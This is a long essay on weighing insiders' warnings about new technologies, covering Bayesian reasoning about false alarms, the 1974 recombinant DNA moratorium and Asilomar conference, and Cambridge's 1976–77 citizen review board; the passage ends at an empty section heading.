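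Selection can also skew testimony towards alarm. A safety department attracts people who are already worried, so some of their concern predates any private information they see there. Political views may have a similar effect. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, proposed that some elite groups' growing concern about new technologies was partly a substitute for ideological criticism of American society. Slovic, in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, adds that scientists' worldviews influence them particularly when they work at the limits of their expertise.

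Insiders usually have a financial interest in reassuring the public, since their salaries and shares depend on sales. PreventionWeb, summarising a European review of neglected warnings, reports that some companies hid or ignored evidence of risk and that some scientists played risks down, sometimes under pressure from vested interests. But people can also make money from alarm, such as by selling protection against the danger or winning grants to study it. Professional habits can keep scientists quiet even when no money is involved. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises scientists who wait for very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm.

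Secrecy agreements mostly keep insiders silent, and what little they do say is likely to be reassuring, because employers rarely punish anyone for saying that all is well. Schyfter and MacKenzie (2018), in *STS and its Challenging Obligations*, discuss the risks that MacKenzie's interviewees took by talking to him. Nuclear weapons staff faced harsh criminal penalties if they broke classification rules. Many financial organisations forbid employees to speak to the press unless someone from public relations is present, and a trader who says too much may be dismissed. The weapons staff were careful to stay within the rules, so MacKenzie's evidence about missiles was limited by what they were allowed to say.

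Outsiders who gain access may also change. MacKenzie says he now sees virtues in markets that he did not see 30 or 40 years earlier, and that it would have been unethical to accept weapons designers' hospitality and then denounce them as warmongers. A visiting inspector or researcher could easily feel the same.

Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, show that scientists' judgements of risk can vary with their field and employer. They compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers, apparently the same people as in the Colorado and New Mexico survey. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and they strongly opposed imposing risks on people who had not consented. Independently of field, scientists at universities or in state and local government saw more risk than business consultants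 and scientists at federal organisations or private research laboratories.

This pattern could arise because employers influence their scientists' judgement, or because scientists who worry less about nuclear waste are more willing to work for a federal weapons laboratory. A single survey can't separate the two explanations. In either case, "scientists think" is a poor summary. In the 1991 results, 43% of the scientists saw slight or no risk in permanent storage, while 25% saw a lot of risk or extreme risk, so a reporter could easily find a qualified scientist for either view.

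### What the public can recognise

The public uses some sensible cues. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that people trusted scientists most and spokespeople for nuclear plants and chemical companies least, which is roughly what you would expect if they knew only who paid each speaker. But people also trust their own side. Sierra Club members trusted national environmental groups most, while business association members trusted those groups about as much as the nuclear plants' spokespeople.

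Confidence is a worse cue. Curry (2018) quotes the economist Charles Manski, who suggests that researchers may believe their colleagues and the public reward strong findings and doubt anyone who expresses uncertainty. If they are right, their audience will trust a bold report more than an honest one full of caveats. If MacKenzie is also right, the most confident witness may be a committed user who has never seen the raw data.

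People also respond differently to alarm and reassurance. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues asked respondents what they would do if a neutral source told them that the risks of nuclear waste were greater than they had believed, or smaller. About 70% of the public said they would probably change their view if told the risks were greater, but just over half said so if told they were smaller. The scientists' figures were closer together, at about 80% and 74%. One scientist explained in the margin of the questionnaire that overestimating the risk would have less serious consequences than underestimating it. That is a good reason to take precautions, but not to believe that the danger is more likely.

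### How far a warning should move an estimate

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(danger | warning) = P(danger) × P(warning | danger) ÷ P(warning)

The vertical bar means "given". P(danger) is the prior, the probability of danger before the warning, and the result is the posterior, the probability after it. P(warning) is the chance of hearing a warning, whether or not the danger is real.

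Suppose that 10 out of 100 new technologies are seriously dangerous, and that insiders warn about 8 of those 10. If insiders also warn about 40% of the 90 that are not seriously dangerous, they raise 36 false alarms. Only 8 of the 44 warnings are correct, so a warning raises the chance of serious danger from 10% to about 18%. If insiders raise false alarms about only 10% of the 90, or 9 technologies, then 8 of the 17 warnings are correct, and a warning raises the chance to about 47%.

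The insiders are equally good at spotting danger in both cases. The difference comes entirely from how often they warn when there is no danger, which is the figure that people arguing about a warning most often leave out. The table adds other cases and shows what to conclude if no insider gives a warning. The prior is 10% in every case.

| Situation | Warn if dangerous | Warn if safe | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
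|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders warn readily | 80% | 40% | 18% | 4% |
| Insiders warn carefully | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2% |
| Careful insiders, but secrecy rules stop nine warnings in ten | 8% | 1% | 47% | 9% |
| Insiders gain from warning either way | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Warning costs insiders their jobs | 40% | 5% | 47% | 7% |

If secrecy rules deter true and false warnings equally, a warning that gets out is as informative as it would be without them. But the rules make silence almost worthless as evidence of safety, so a company that forbids its staff to speak can't reasonably cite their lack of complaints.

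### Many signatures from one workplace

An open letter with ten signatures can be much stronger evidence than a single warning. The insiders who warn readily are twice as likely to raise an alarm when the danger is real as when it isn't. The prior odds of danger are 1 to 9, so one warning from them doubles the odds to 2 to 9, the 18% above. If each further warning were independent, it would double the odds again, and ten warnings in total would raise them to 1,024 to 9, or over 99%.

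Signatures are independent if, once we know whether the danger is real, learning that one engineer has signed tells us nothing more about whether the next one will. Colleagues' signatures rarely meet this condition. Colleagues may have read the same test report and discussed it, and whatever brought one worried person into the team probably brought in others. In the extreme case, nine of them sign only because the first one did, so the ten signatures count as one and the probability that the danger is real is still 18%. Real letters fall somewhere between this case and full independence, and signatures from rival firms or from people who ran separate tests add much more. The same applies to reassurance, so 500 employees who all trust one safety analysis should not be counted as 500 independent assessments.

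Hansen and Tickner's account of the American swine flu scare, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, shows that experts on official committees can have this problem too. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. At a meeting in March, most members of a federal advisory committee favoured vaccinating the whole population as soon as possible.

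The committee members had little information beyond the outbreak at Fort Dix, and several theories current at the time also suggested that an epidemic was likely, including one that major epidemics came every eleven years. One member suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but according to the minutes, the members never really discussed this at the meeting. The government vaccinated 40 million people, and the epidemic never came. The committee members were well informed and apparently sincere, but their agreement added little to the evidence from Fort Dix.

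### Is alarm a form of marketing?

Some critics dismiss insiders' warnings as advertising. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful may interest investors and customers in that power. It may also hope the warning leads to regulations that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. If the company would benefit from the warning even if it were false, outsiders should expect to hear it whether or not it is true.

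At most, this objection shows that a warning is uninformative, not that the danger is unreal. In the table, the probability of danger stays at 10% if insiders gain from warning whether or not the danger is real. Someone who lowers their estimate because an executive has exaggerated is also making a mistake, unless they think executives exaggerate less when the danger is real.

The objection that alarm is profitable also applies much better to a chief executive who is raising money and describes a future product in vague terms than to ordinary employees, who may get none of the benefit. O'Donovan and colleagues found that AI researchers in firms were more likely than those elsewhere to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7%, compared with 4% elsewhere). These results don't show what the firms' leaders were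 doing, but they would be surprising if the whole industry had found alarm profitable.

The usual reply is that some insiders lose money or a job by giving a warning. The biologists who called for a moratorium in 1974 were asking to stop experiments of their own, and some AI staff have resigned over safety. Few people would give up a salary for a warning they did not believe, so the prospect of a large loss should deter false warnings more than true ones. In the table, it lowers the rate of true warnings from 80% to 40% and the rate of false ones from 40% to 5%, which makes a warning much more convincing. But insiders then stay silent about 60% of the real dangers.

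Outsiders need to check what an insider gave up to give a warning. A person who resigns may have a better offer from a competitor, and a book contract can make up for some lost wages. Even a real sacrifice is evidence only of sincerity, and sincere people can be wrong, as most radiation-protection authorities thought Gofman and Tamplin were. Documents can help because outsiders can examine them without knowing the leaker's motives. An example is the internal Facebook research that a former employee released in 2021.

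### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

To apply Bayes' rule to real warnings, one would want to know how often they are false. Hansen and Tickner came closest to finding this out for health and the environment. They looked for regulatory false positives, cases in which a government acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the risk did not exist. They collected 88 alleged examples and checked each against expert reviews or the scientific literature.

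Only four of the 88 supposed false alarms were judged to be genuine false alarms. They were the swine flu programme, the 1977 decision to require a label warning that the artificial sweetener saccharin might cause cancer, the US government's reluctance to allow food irradiation, and its 1971 decision to have more corn planted in case a crop disease returned. About a third of the 88 were real risks, such as acid rain, and the science was still unsettled for about another third. The rest included alarms that had never led to regulation and cases in which critics had looked at only one of several harms.

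This result is embarrassing for people who complain about false alarms because of how the cases were selected. Hansen and Tickner searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and most of their examples came from only four publications, one of which described its cases as "unfounded health scares". Most of the examples did not hold up, even though writers who want to prove that regulators overreact would be expected to choose their best ones.

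The figure of 4 false warnings in 88, or about 5%, is not a reliable estimate of how often warnings are false, because the 88 cases are a collection of complaints, not a random sample of all warnings. The definition also excludes some obvious false alarms. For example, the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism does not count because no government restricted the vaccine, even though large studies found no link and vaccination rates fell in the United Kingdom. Unsettled cases also count in favour of the warnings, though some will probably turn out to be harmless.

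Some of the classifications are debatable. Hansen and Tickner rejected the claim that fear of accidents had unjustifiably stopped nuclear construction in the United States, partly because waste and high costs were also reasons not to build. Those are fair reasons, but they don't show whether people had overestimated the chance of an accident. The review appeared in a European Environment Agency volume mostly about warnings that governments had ignored, and other reviewers might have classified some cases differently.

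The 40% and 10% in the worked example are shares of safe technologies that insiders warn about. Even a perfect count of false alarms would not be enough to measure such a share, because someone would also have to count the safe technologies that nobody warned about. In addition, many of the 88 alarms came from regulators, outside scientists or campaigners, who may raise false alarms more or less often than insiders do.

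Acting on a warning that turns out to be false can still be reasonable. The influenza pandemic of 1957 killed about 70,000 people in the United States and cost the country about $7 billion. If vaccination would have prevented a repeat of 1957, the swine flu programme was worth its $135 million budget as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 2%, even without counting the lives saved. This calculation leaves out inflation and the harm the programme did, including some deaths. Storing the vaccine might have avoided those deaths, but the director of the Center for Disease Control and a few committee members reportedly thought that distributing it would take too long once an epidemic had begun.

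## How scientists paused and regulated recombinant DNA

In 1974, a group of biologists asked for a halt to some of their own experiments. They had little to gain from the warning, so outsiders had good reason to take it seriously, but many of the biologists were already changing their minds by the time most outsiders heard about it.

### The technique and the feared accident

Recombinant DNA depends on enzymes that cut DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that a doctoral student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated one called EcoRI in 1972. EcoRI leaves a "sticky" end on each piece of DNA, and Janet Mertz, a student in Berg's laboratory at Stanford, found that pieces cut this way stick to each other. A researcher can therefore cut open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and sometimes pass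 to one another, insert a foreign gene, and put the ring into *E. coli*. The bacterium then copies the foreign gene each time it divides.

Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen first joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. They and others soon moved genes from a toad into *E. coli*. In *The Manipulation of Genes*, Cohen recalls that they called the results DNA chimeras, after the mythical animal with a lion's head, a goat's body and a serpent's tail.

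The accident that scientists feared had several steps. A researcher puts a gene from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, and some of the bacteria leave the laboratory on someone's hands or down a drain. They settle in people's intestines, spread, and pass the plasmid to other bacteria. The gene then gives people cancer. In other versions, it makes a toxin or protects an infection from antibiotics. Nobody is hurt unless every step happens, so the risk from one experiment is roughly:

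P(harm) = P(escape) × P(spread, if they escape) × P(gene does harm, if they spread)

In 1973 nobody could reliably estimate any of these. Escape was certainly possible. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during the controversy. He writes that many molecular biologists had only rudimentary training in handling germs. They moved cultures by sucking them into a glass tube, with a cotton plug to protect their mouths.

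Harm from the gene also seemed plausible. Berg was working with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and had contaminated some early polio vaccine. At a conference in January 1973, experts found no evidence that any of the viruses they reviewed caused human cancer. The several million people who had received contaminated vaccine showed no sign of unusual cancer rates, but the available records were too limited to settle the matter.

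The scientists at this conference also disagreed about how much risk to accept. Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, replied that those who died could easily be people with no part in the work or its fame.

### The letters of 1973 and 1974

In June 1973, Boyer described what EcoRI could do at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal gathering of specialists in New Hampshire. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs to schedule a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour of discussion, the participants who were still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee, and agreed to publish their request. The chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote in a draft of the request that certain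 hybrid molecules were "potentially hazardous to both laboratory workers and the public".

The Academy asked Berg to take charge. According to Time's 1977 article *Doomsday*, he had an extra reason to act, because scientists were asking Cohen and others for plasmids, and some of them planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. In April 1974 Berg met six colleagues for a day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He later recalled that one of them, Norton Zinder, had said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

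They did so that July. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, in combinations not already found in nature
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself

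They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. The eleven signatories, who included Watson, Boyer and Cohen, wrote that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile research would be delayed or abandoned.

The pause was voluntary, and nobody could enforce it on every laboratory in the world, but scientists universally complied, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015). Grace wrote this case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on what the episode could teach people preparing for risks from AI. She quotes the historian Sheldon Krimsky, who thought the list of signatories read like a "Who's Who in molecular biology", so a young researcher who ignored them would have offended the people likely to review their next grant application.

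### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Roughly 90 were American, and the others came from 12 countries. Berg chose the final list of guests. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended.

The scientists quarrelled almost at once. One working group proposed an elaborate system of restrictions on plasmid experiments. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal disease, asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that could cause such an epidemic. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little. They were insiders to the new technique, but judging whether an escaped bacterium would spread required expertise in infectious disease, which Anderson had. Watson, who had signed the 1974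 letter, now called for an end to the pause. Maxine Singer, who had co-chaired the Gordon Conference, asked what had changed in six months.

Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, helped end the deadlock by promoting biological containment. Researchers would use bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside a laboratory, in addition to walls and filters. A group of virus specialists stayed up that night and had a design on paper by morning.

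On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described who might sue the scientists after an accident, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might have final authority over their experiments. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to agree on rules of their own. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and Berg put it to a vote just before lunch on the last day. Only four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen, who objected that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording. The near-unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it looks that the scientists agreed about the risk, because those who disagreed could still want to keep Congress from deciding for them.

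### Matching containment to risk

The main principle of the published version, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), is that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Berg and colleagues sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk. DNA from warm-blooded animals needed at least moderate-risk containment, because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. DNA from a frog or a fish usually needed only low-risk containment. Some experiments were too dangerous to do for the time being, including those with DNA from highly dangerous germs and those that used more than 10 litres of bacteria able to make a harmful product.

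The organisers admitted that the risk estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They recommended starting with strict rules and changing them as evidence came in.

The NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference, and the NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. These gave each experiment a physical containment level from P1 to P4 and a biological containment level from EK1 to EK3. According to the National Library of Medicine, P3 laboratories had to keep their air pressure lower than the pressure outside so that air would flow in through an open door, not out, and EK2 experiments had to use *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

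Physical containment lowers the chance that bacteria escape, and biological containment lowers the chance that they spread. Neither had to be perfect, because the two probabilities multiply if they are independent. A millilitre of dense culture contains about a billion *E. coli*, of which around ten would survive a spill under EK2 containment. If a 10-litre vat burst, around 100,000 would survive, which helps explain the caution about large volumes.

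Laboratories that took NIH money had to follow the guidelines, and Grace found that companies widely followed them too, though nothing obliged them to.

### Why the scientists became less worried

Most of the experiments used a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which came from a Stanford patient in the 1920s and had lived in laboratories ever since. At Asilomar, Anderson and a British colleague had presented evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The working group on plasmids had also considered how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for people to reflect on this point.

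They got another chance in June 1977, when the NIH brought specialists in infectious disease and gut bacteria to a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts. The specialists agreed that inserting foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into a germ that could cause an epidemic. A bacterium needs several abilities to cause an intestinal epidemic, such as surviving the stomach, holding on to the gut wall and competing with the bacteria already there, and K-12 had lost too many of them for one added gene to make up for the loss. If they were right, the chance of spread was very small even for K-12 bacteria that nobody had deliberately weakened.

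Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama greatly changed his view of the risks. In August 1974 he sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum in which he promised to stop some of his own experiments and argued for tighter restrictions. He then developed weakened strains of K-12 for other researchers to use. By June 1977 he had come to regard genetic engineering with K-12 as harmless and wanted the NIH to relax its rules for it (Curtiss 1977).

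Tests of the weakened strains gave mixed results. One strain failed to colonise the guts even of germ-free rats and mice, which have no bacteria of their own to compete with it. But in tests on people, disabled strains survived at higher levels than predicted, and Grace also concludes that these bacteria were hardier than scientists had believed. The error made the strains seem safer than they were, though it mattered less than it might have because ordinary K-12 also turned out to colonise the gut poorly.

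By then researchers had completed more than 250 recombinant DNA studies with no sign of harm, but that record couldn't rule out a serious risk. If every study had the same chance of causing harm, 250 studies without harm would only show, with 95% confidence, that the chance was below about 1.2% per study. Even a 1% risk of an epidemic from each experiment would be intolerable. Cancers could also take years to appear. Evidence about how the bacteria behaved was therefore much more useful than a good safety record.

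Some of this evidence came from experiments with polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can give them tumours. In 1979, Israel and colleagues at the NIH reported that they had put the virus's complete, potentially infectious DNA into plasmids and the plasmids into *E. coli*. They tested both the live bacteria and the purified plasmid DNA in mice, by feeding and by injection. None of the mice caught polyoma.

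This was a good design because the team assumed that the bacteria had already escaped and entered an animal, and tested whether the gene would then do harm. But they tested only one virus in one kind of animal, and a bacterium that fails to release a virus might still make a toxin. In December 1979, two critics argued in *Nature* that the polyoma research had actually pointed to a danger. That month a member of the NIH's own advisory committee cited their article in a letter to Fredrickson, asking him not to relax the rules any further and warning that every exemption would lead to pressure for another.

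That prediction was largely correct, but that doesn't mean the exemptions were mistakes. The NIH made its first big revision to the guidelines at the end of 1978. According to the National Library of Medicine's introduction to an *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary*, the new rules greatly eased the containment of K-12 experiments because of a growing realisation that they did not pose the hazards scientists had feared. The NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months. In September 1979 the advisory committee voted to exempt most K-12 work. Fredrickson kept a minimal level of containment but simplified the reporting, and the NIH granted most of the exemption in 1981. In 1982 it decided against making the guidelines voluntary, but it removed the remaining outright bans and simplified the other rules.

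Berg's group had asked for this kind of revision in 1975. In December 1979, one of the scientists who had called for the pause wrote to Fredrickson that they had imagined researchers using many strains of *E. coli*, including some that could live in people. If they had known that everyone would use K-12, and how safe it was, they would probably not have raised the issue in the way they did.

### The public hears the warning late

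Scientists were most worried in 1974, when few other people were paying attention. Press reports after Asilomar were mostly respectful. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist who opposed the research, recalls in Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025) that the issue was rather abstract until the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held televised hearings in June 1976 on a planned Harvard laboratory. In March 1977, three months before the Falmouth workshop, protesters sang "We shall not be cloned" at a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences. Eight other cities and two states eventually passed their own laws.

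Congress was also most active in 1977. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reported that year that Senator Edward Kennedy had sponsored a bill to set up a federal commission to license laboratories. Members introduced about sixteen bills over a few years, and in early 1977 people assumed there would be a law and were arguing about what it would contain.

Scientists lobbied hard against the bills. Legislators who had hoped to act on the scientists' warning now heard some of the same scientists withdraw it. In October 1977, one of those who had asked for the pause wrote that the available evidence did not support the original fear, and that the House bill would slow research and delay its benefits. Kennedy had withdrawn his support for his own bill by then, and no federal bill became law. The evidence was only one of the obstacles the bills faced. Universities and researchers also had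 a strong interest in avoiding licences and inspectors, and several bills were competing for support.

Nobody appears to have asked scientists and the public the same survey question in both 1974 and 1977, so the evidence for this lag comes from people's actions. Protesters and city councillors may not have been typical of the public, and some of the most prominent opponents were biologists, including King and the Harvard Nobel laureate George Wald. Still, most of the protests, local laws and federal bills came after the scientists had ended their pause, and some came after they had started to relax the rules.

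The pause was one reason for the delayed alarm. For the fiftieth anniversary of the hearings, the local news site Cambridge Day interviewed Bob Neer, who later helped write the city's rules for private companies. Neer recalled that people saw the scientists' restraint as an admission of guilt and thought, "Where there's smoke, there's fire". The safety levels may also have alarmed people, because Harvard wanted a P3 laboratory, which is one level below the facilities for the deadliest germs.

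These residents were reasoning quite well. The warning was stronger evidence than the reassurance three years later, because the scientists gave up some of their experiments when they issued the warning, whereas the reassurance let them carry on. Someone who applied the same standard to both statements would have become alarmed quickly and calmed down slowly. If the residents made a mistake, it was to think that scientists would pause only if they believed harm was likely, when the 1974 letter had made clear that they did not know whether it was.

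Singer had urged caution at Asilomar, but when she went to Cambridge to defend the guidelines, people treated her as someone who was unconcerned about the risks. "I have been concerned, and I continue to be concerned", she told the council. In a March 1977 television interview quoted in Distillations, Berg said that speaking out had been right at the time, but that he did not know what he would say if he had to do it again.

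### Did Asilomar work?

Admirers see Asilomar as a rare case of scientists acting before anyone was hurt. An article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society calls the moratorium unprecedented, "but it worked". It did achieve its immediate aims, since scientists stopped, agreed on rules and went back to work after about seven months. Grace adds that the rules improved laboratory safety in general, which was badly needed when researchers were pipetting bacteria by mouth. The rules were also easy to change, because a committee that meets every few months can drop a restriction much faster than Congress can amend a law.

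Grace concludes that the dangers were close to non-existent, so Asilomar probably had no disaster to prevent. The precaution could still have been reasonable, as with swine flu. Fredrickson goes further and argues that nobody should judge the conference by hazards that failed to appear later, since the people there could not have known. But Anderson's evidence was available in 1975, and scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better.

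If the danger had been real, the rules might not have been enough. Grace imagines organisms that escape about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of escape. The precautions prevent half the harm if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but if it destroys civilisation, they only delay that by about a month. To avoid a danger that severe, scientists would have needed to abandon a whole field of research, perhaps for good, and their compliance with a short pause is little evidence that they would have done so.

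Critics complain instead that the conference's scope was too narrow. The organisers deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. Krimsky objected that they considered mainly the experiments scientists wanted to do, and ignored commercial uses. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant who voted against the final statement, thought the meeting lacked ecologists. On the third day, the participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists who wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

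Critics made the same objection to the NIH guidelines. David Hogness, who led a subcommittee that drafted them, was himself inserting unidentified fruit-fly genes into bacteria, according to Time. King told the Cambridge council that this was like letting the tobacco industry write the rules for tobacco safety. He was right that the scientists writing the rules stood to gain from permissive ones, and that the people who would bear the risk had no vote. But the comparison is unfair in one respect, because the scientists began by publicly warning that their own work might be dangerous, and the tobacco companies did not.

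The narrow agenda made agreement easier. Biologists could estimate whether a bacterium would survive in the gut, but they had no special authority on whether parents should be able to choose their children's genes. Grace notes that scientists later tried a similar process for stem-cell research, where the main dispute was moral, and it apparently failed. Baltimore told Grace that natural organisms were still more promising as weapons than engineered ones, so leaving weapons off the agenda had apparently done little harm by 2015. Leaving out the public caused more obvious problems, because people who might have argued with the scientists in 1975 instead did so in city halls and Congress over the next few years.

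Marken, who helped to organise discussions at the fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025, criticises Asilomar in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* for encouraging people to equate physical containment with safety. That approach works for a bacterium meant to stay in a laboratory, but it offers no guidance on organisms meant for release, such as the genetically modified crops at issue in the later dispute over genetically modified food.

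## How citizens decided in Cambridge and South Korea

The organisers of Asilomar kept the decision among scientists. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, instead asked a board of residents whether Harvard could safely run a laboratory with P3 containment, the second-highest level. In 2017, South Korea's government asked a group of citizens whether to finish two half-built nuclear reactors. Both groups said yes, but it is harder to tell whether anyone became less worried.

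### Harvard's laboratory

In February 1976, Harvard placed a classified advertisement in a newspaper inviting residents to a meeting about renovating space for research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids". The notice didn't mention recombinant DNA, and few people came, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history of how towns around Boston regulated the technology. But several of Harvard's own biologists objected to the plan, and in June a local weekly ran a cover story headed "Biohazards at Harvard".

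The story reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed baiting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to ease parking. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records that at the council's hearings on 23 June and 7 July, he told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room did not know their abbreviations. He also asked whether it would be safer to do this work in a maximum-security laboratory far from any city. It was a good question, because the federal rules matched containment to the experiment and ignored how many people lived nearby. When Vellucci asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if this happened in his home town, the dean admitted that he would sympathise.

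The hearings were less balanced than they looked. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers on both sides. On 7 July the council voted 5-4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, while lower-risk experiments continued. The council later added three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, and then another 30 days in January 1977, for a total of seven months. The pause had little effect on Harvard, because its new laboratory would not be ready until June, but MIT had P3 laboratories ready from late December.

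### Nine residents

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In a letter to the councillors (City of Cambridge, 1976), Sullivan explained that he had considered a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a panel of scientists, because scientists had started the dispute and he thought it would be extremely difficult to find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. He chose residents from different walks of life instead.

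Later accounts give the board seven, eight or nine members. Sullivan appointed nine, including the city's health commissioner as chairman, and Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* listed all nine by name at the time. By January 1977 the vice-chairman, former mayor Daniel Hayes, was chairing the board, and Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* counted eight members. The commissioner had probably left by then, since an acting commissioner reported to the council that month. The source of the figure of seven is less clear.

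The members included a structural engineer, a nun from a Catholic hospital, a public health nurse and a former councillor. None had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day, but one was a doctor certified in infectious diseases, an expertise that the working group on plasmids had lacked at Asilomar. Another was Sheldon Krimsky, who later wrote a history of the controversy. Scheffler describes him as aligned with Science for the People, so Sullivan had not entirely kept out people with prior views.

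Sullivan gave the board two months, and it took more than four. The members met twice a week and acted like a jury, with advocates presenting each side. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. In their report, they argued that because they were not scientists, they never had to worry about the universities losing grants or researchers. They set aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as outside their remit, which probably helped them reach a unanimous verdict.

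### What the board added to the federal rules

The board recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with extra precautions. The council adopted nearly all of its proposals on 7 February 1977, by 9 votes to 0. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied the guidelines to everyone in the city, whereas the NIH could compel only the laboratories it funded. It also required:

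- weakened bacteria of at least the EK2 standard in every P3 experiment
- a safety manual, and training for all laboratory staff
- checks that the host bacteria were a pure strain, and tests of whether the engineered ones resisted common antibiotics
- attempts to detect the bacteria in workers' intestines, and a report to the city on any unusual illness
- at least one unaffiliated resident on each institution's own safety committee

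A new city committee would review every proposal and inspect laboratories. Offenders faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close their laboratories. The ordinance banned experiments that needed more than P3 and EK2 containment. If the NIH later lowered the containment level for an experiment, researchers in Cambridge would still need the committee's approval before using the lower level.

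Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought that EK2 bacteria in a P3 laboratory would be safe enough even for P4 experiments. Hayes replied that the NIH might soon downgrade some P4 experiments to P3, and that the requirement added a precaution with little trouble for the researcher. David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, complained to MIT's provost that the ordinance forbade work the NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now."

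### Less afraid, or only willing to accept a rule?

People in Cambridge settled the question without coming to agree, and Vellucci is a clear example. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, voted for the ordinance with everyone else, and then filed an affidavit recording his opposition to it. Councillor Barbara Ackermann, who had guided the proposals through, thought the research worthwhile, but she also argued that scientists would otherwise do it in their basements in nearby Belmont. A councillor could accept that argument without thinking the research any safer. Meselson and the Nobel laureate George Wald both praised the board but continued to disagree with each other.

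Nobody appears to have surveyed the residents before and after, so most of the evidence comes from later hearings. In 1980 the biotechnology company Biogen proposed a laboratory in East Cambridge. A former member of the review board, speaking as "Mrs. Average Citizen", told a hearing that she and her neighbours were "frightened, we are very, very frightened". She may have thought a company growing bacteria in much greater volumes was very different from a university laboratory, but months of testimony in 1976 had not persuaded her that the technique was harmless everywhere. In April 1981 the council extended its rules to private firms, with only Vellucci voting against.

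When Biogen applied to expand in May 1982, no citizens came to object. They might have stopped worrying, or they might have been busy that evening. A few weeks later, a technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink, and old concerns revived so quickly that Biogen's president sampled sewer water himself. On another occasion, firefighters answering an alarm at Biogen refused to enter because they feared what was inside.

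Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) says that residents now "feel protected by the process", and that recent disputes over laboratories have been about nuisance and housing. This is plausible, but it is a regulator's description of its own work, and people can feel protected by rules that are not in force. The council accidentally repealed the 1977 ordinance in 1978, and Scheffler relates that the mistake came to light two years later through a letter of inquiry from Biogen.

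### Why the biotechnology boom is weak evidence

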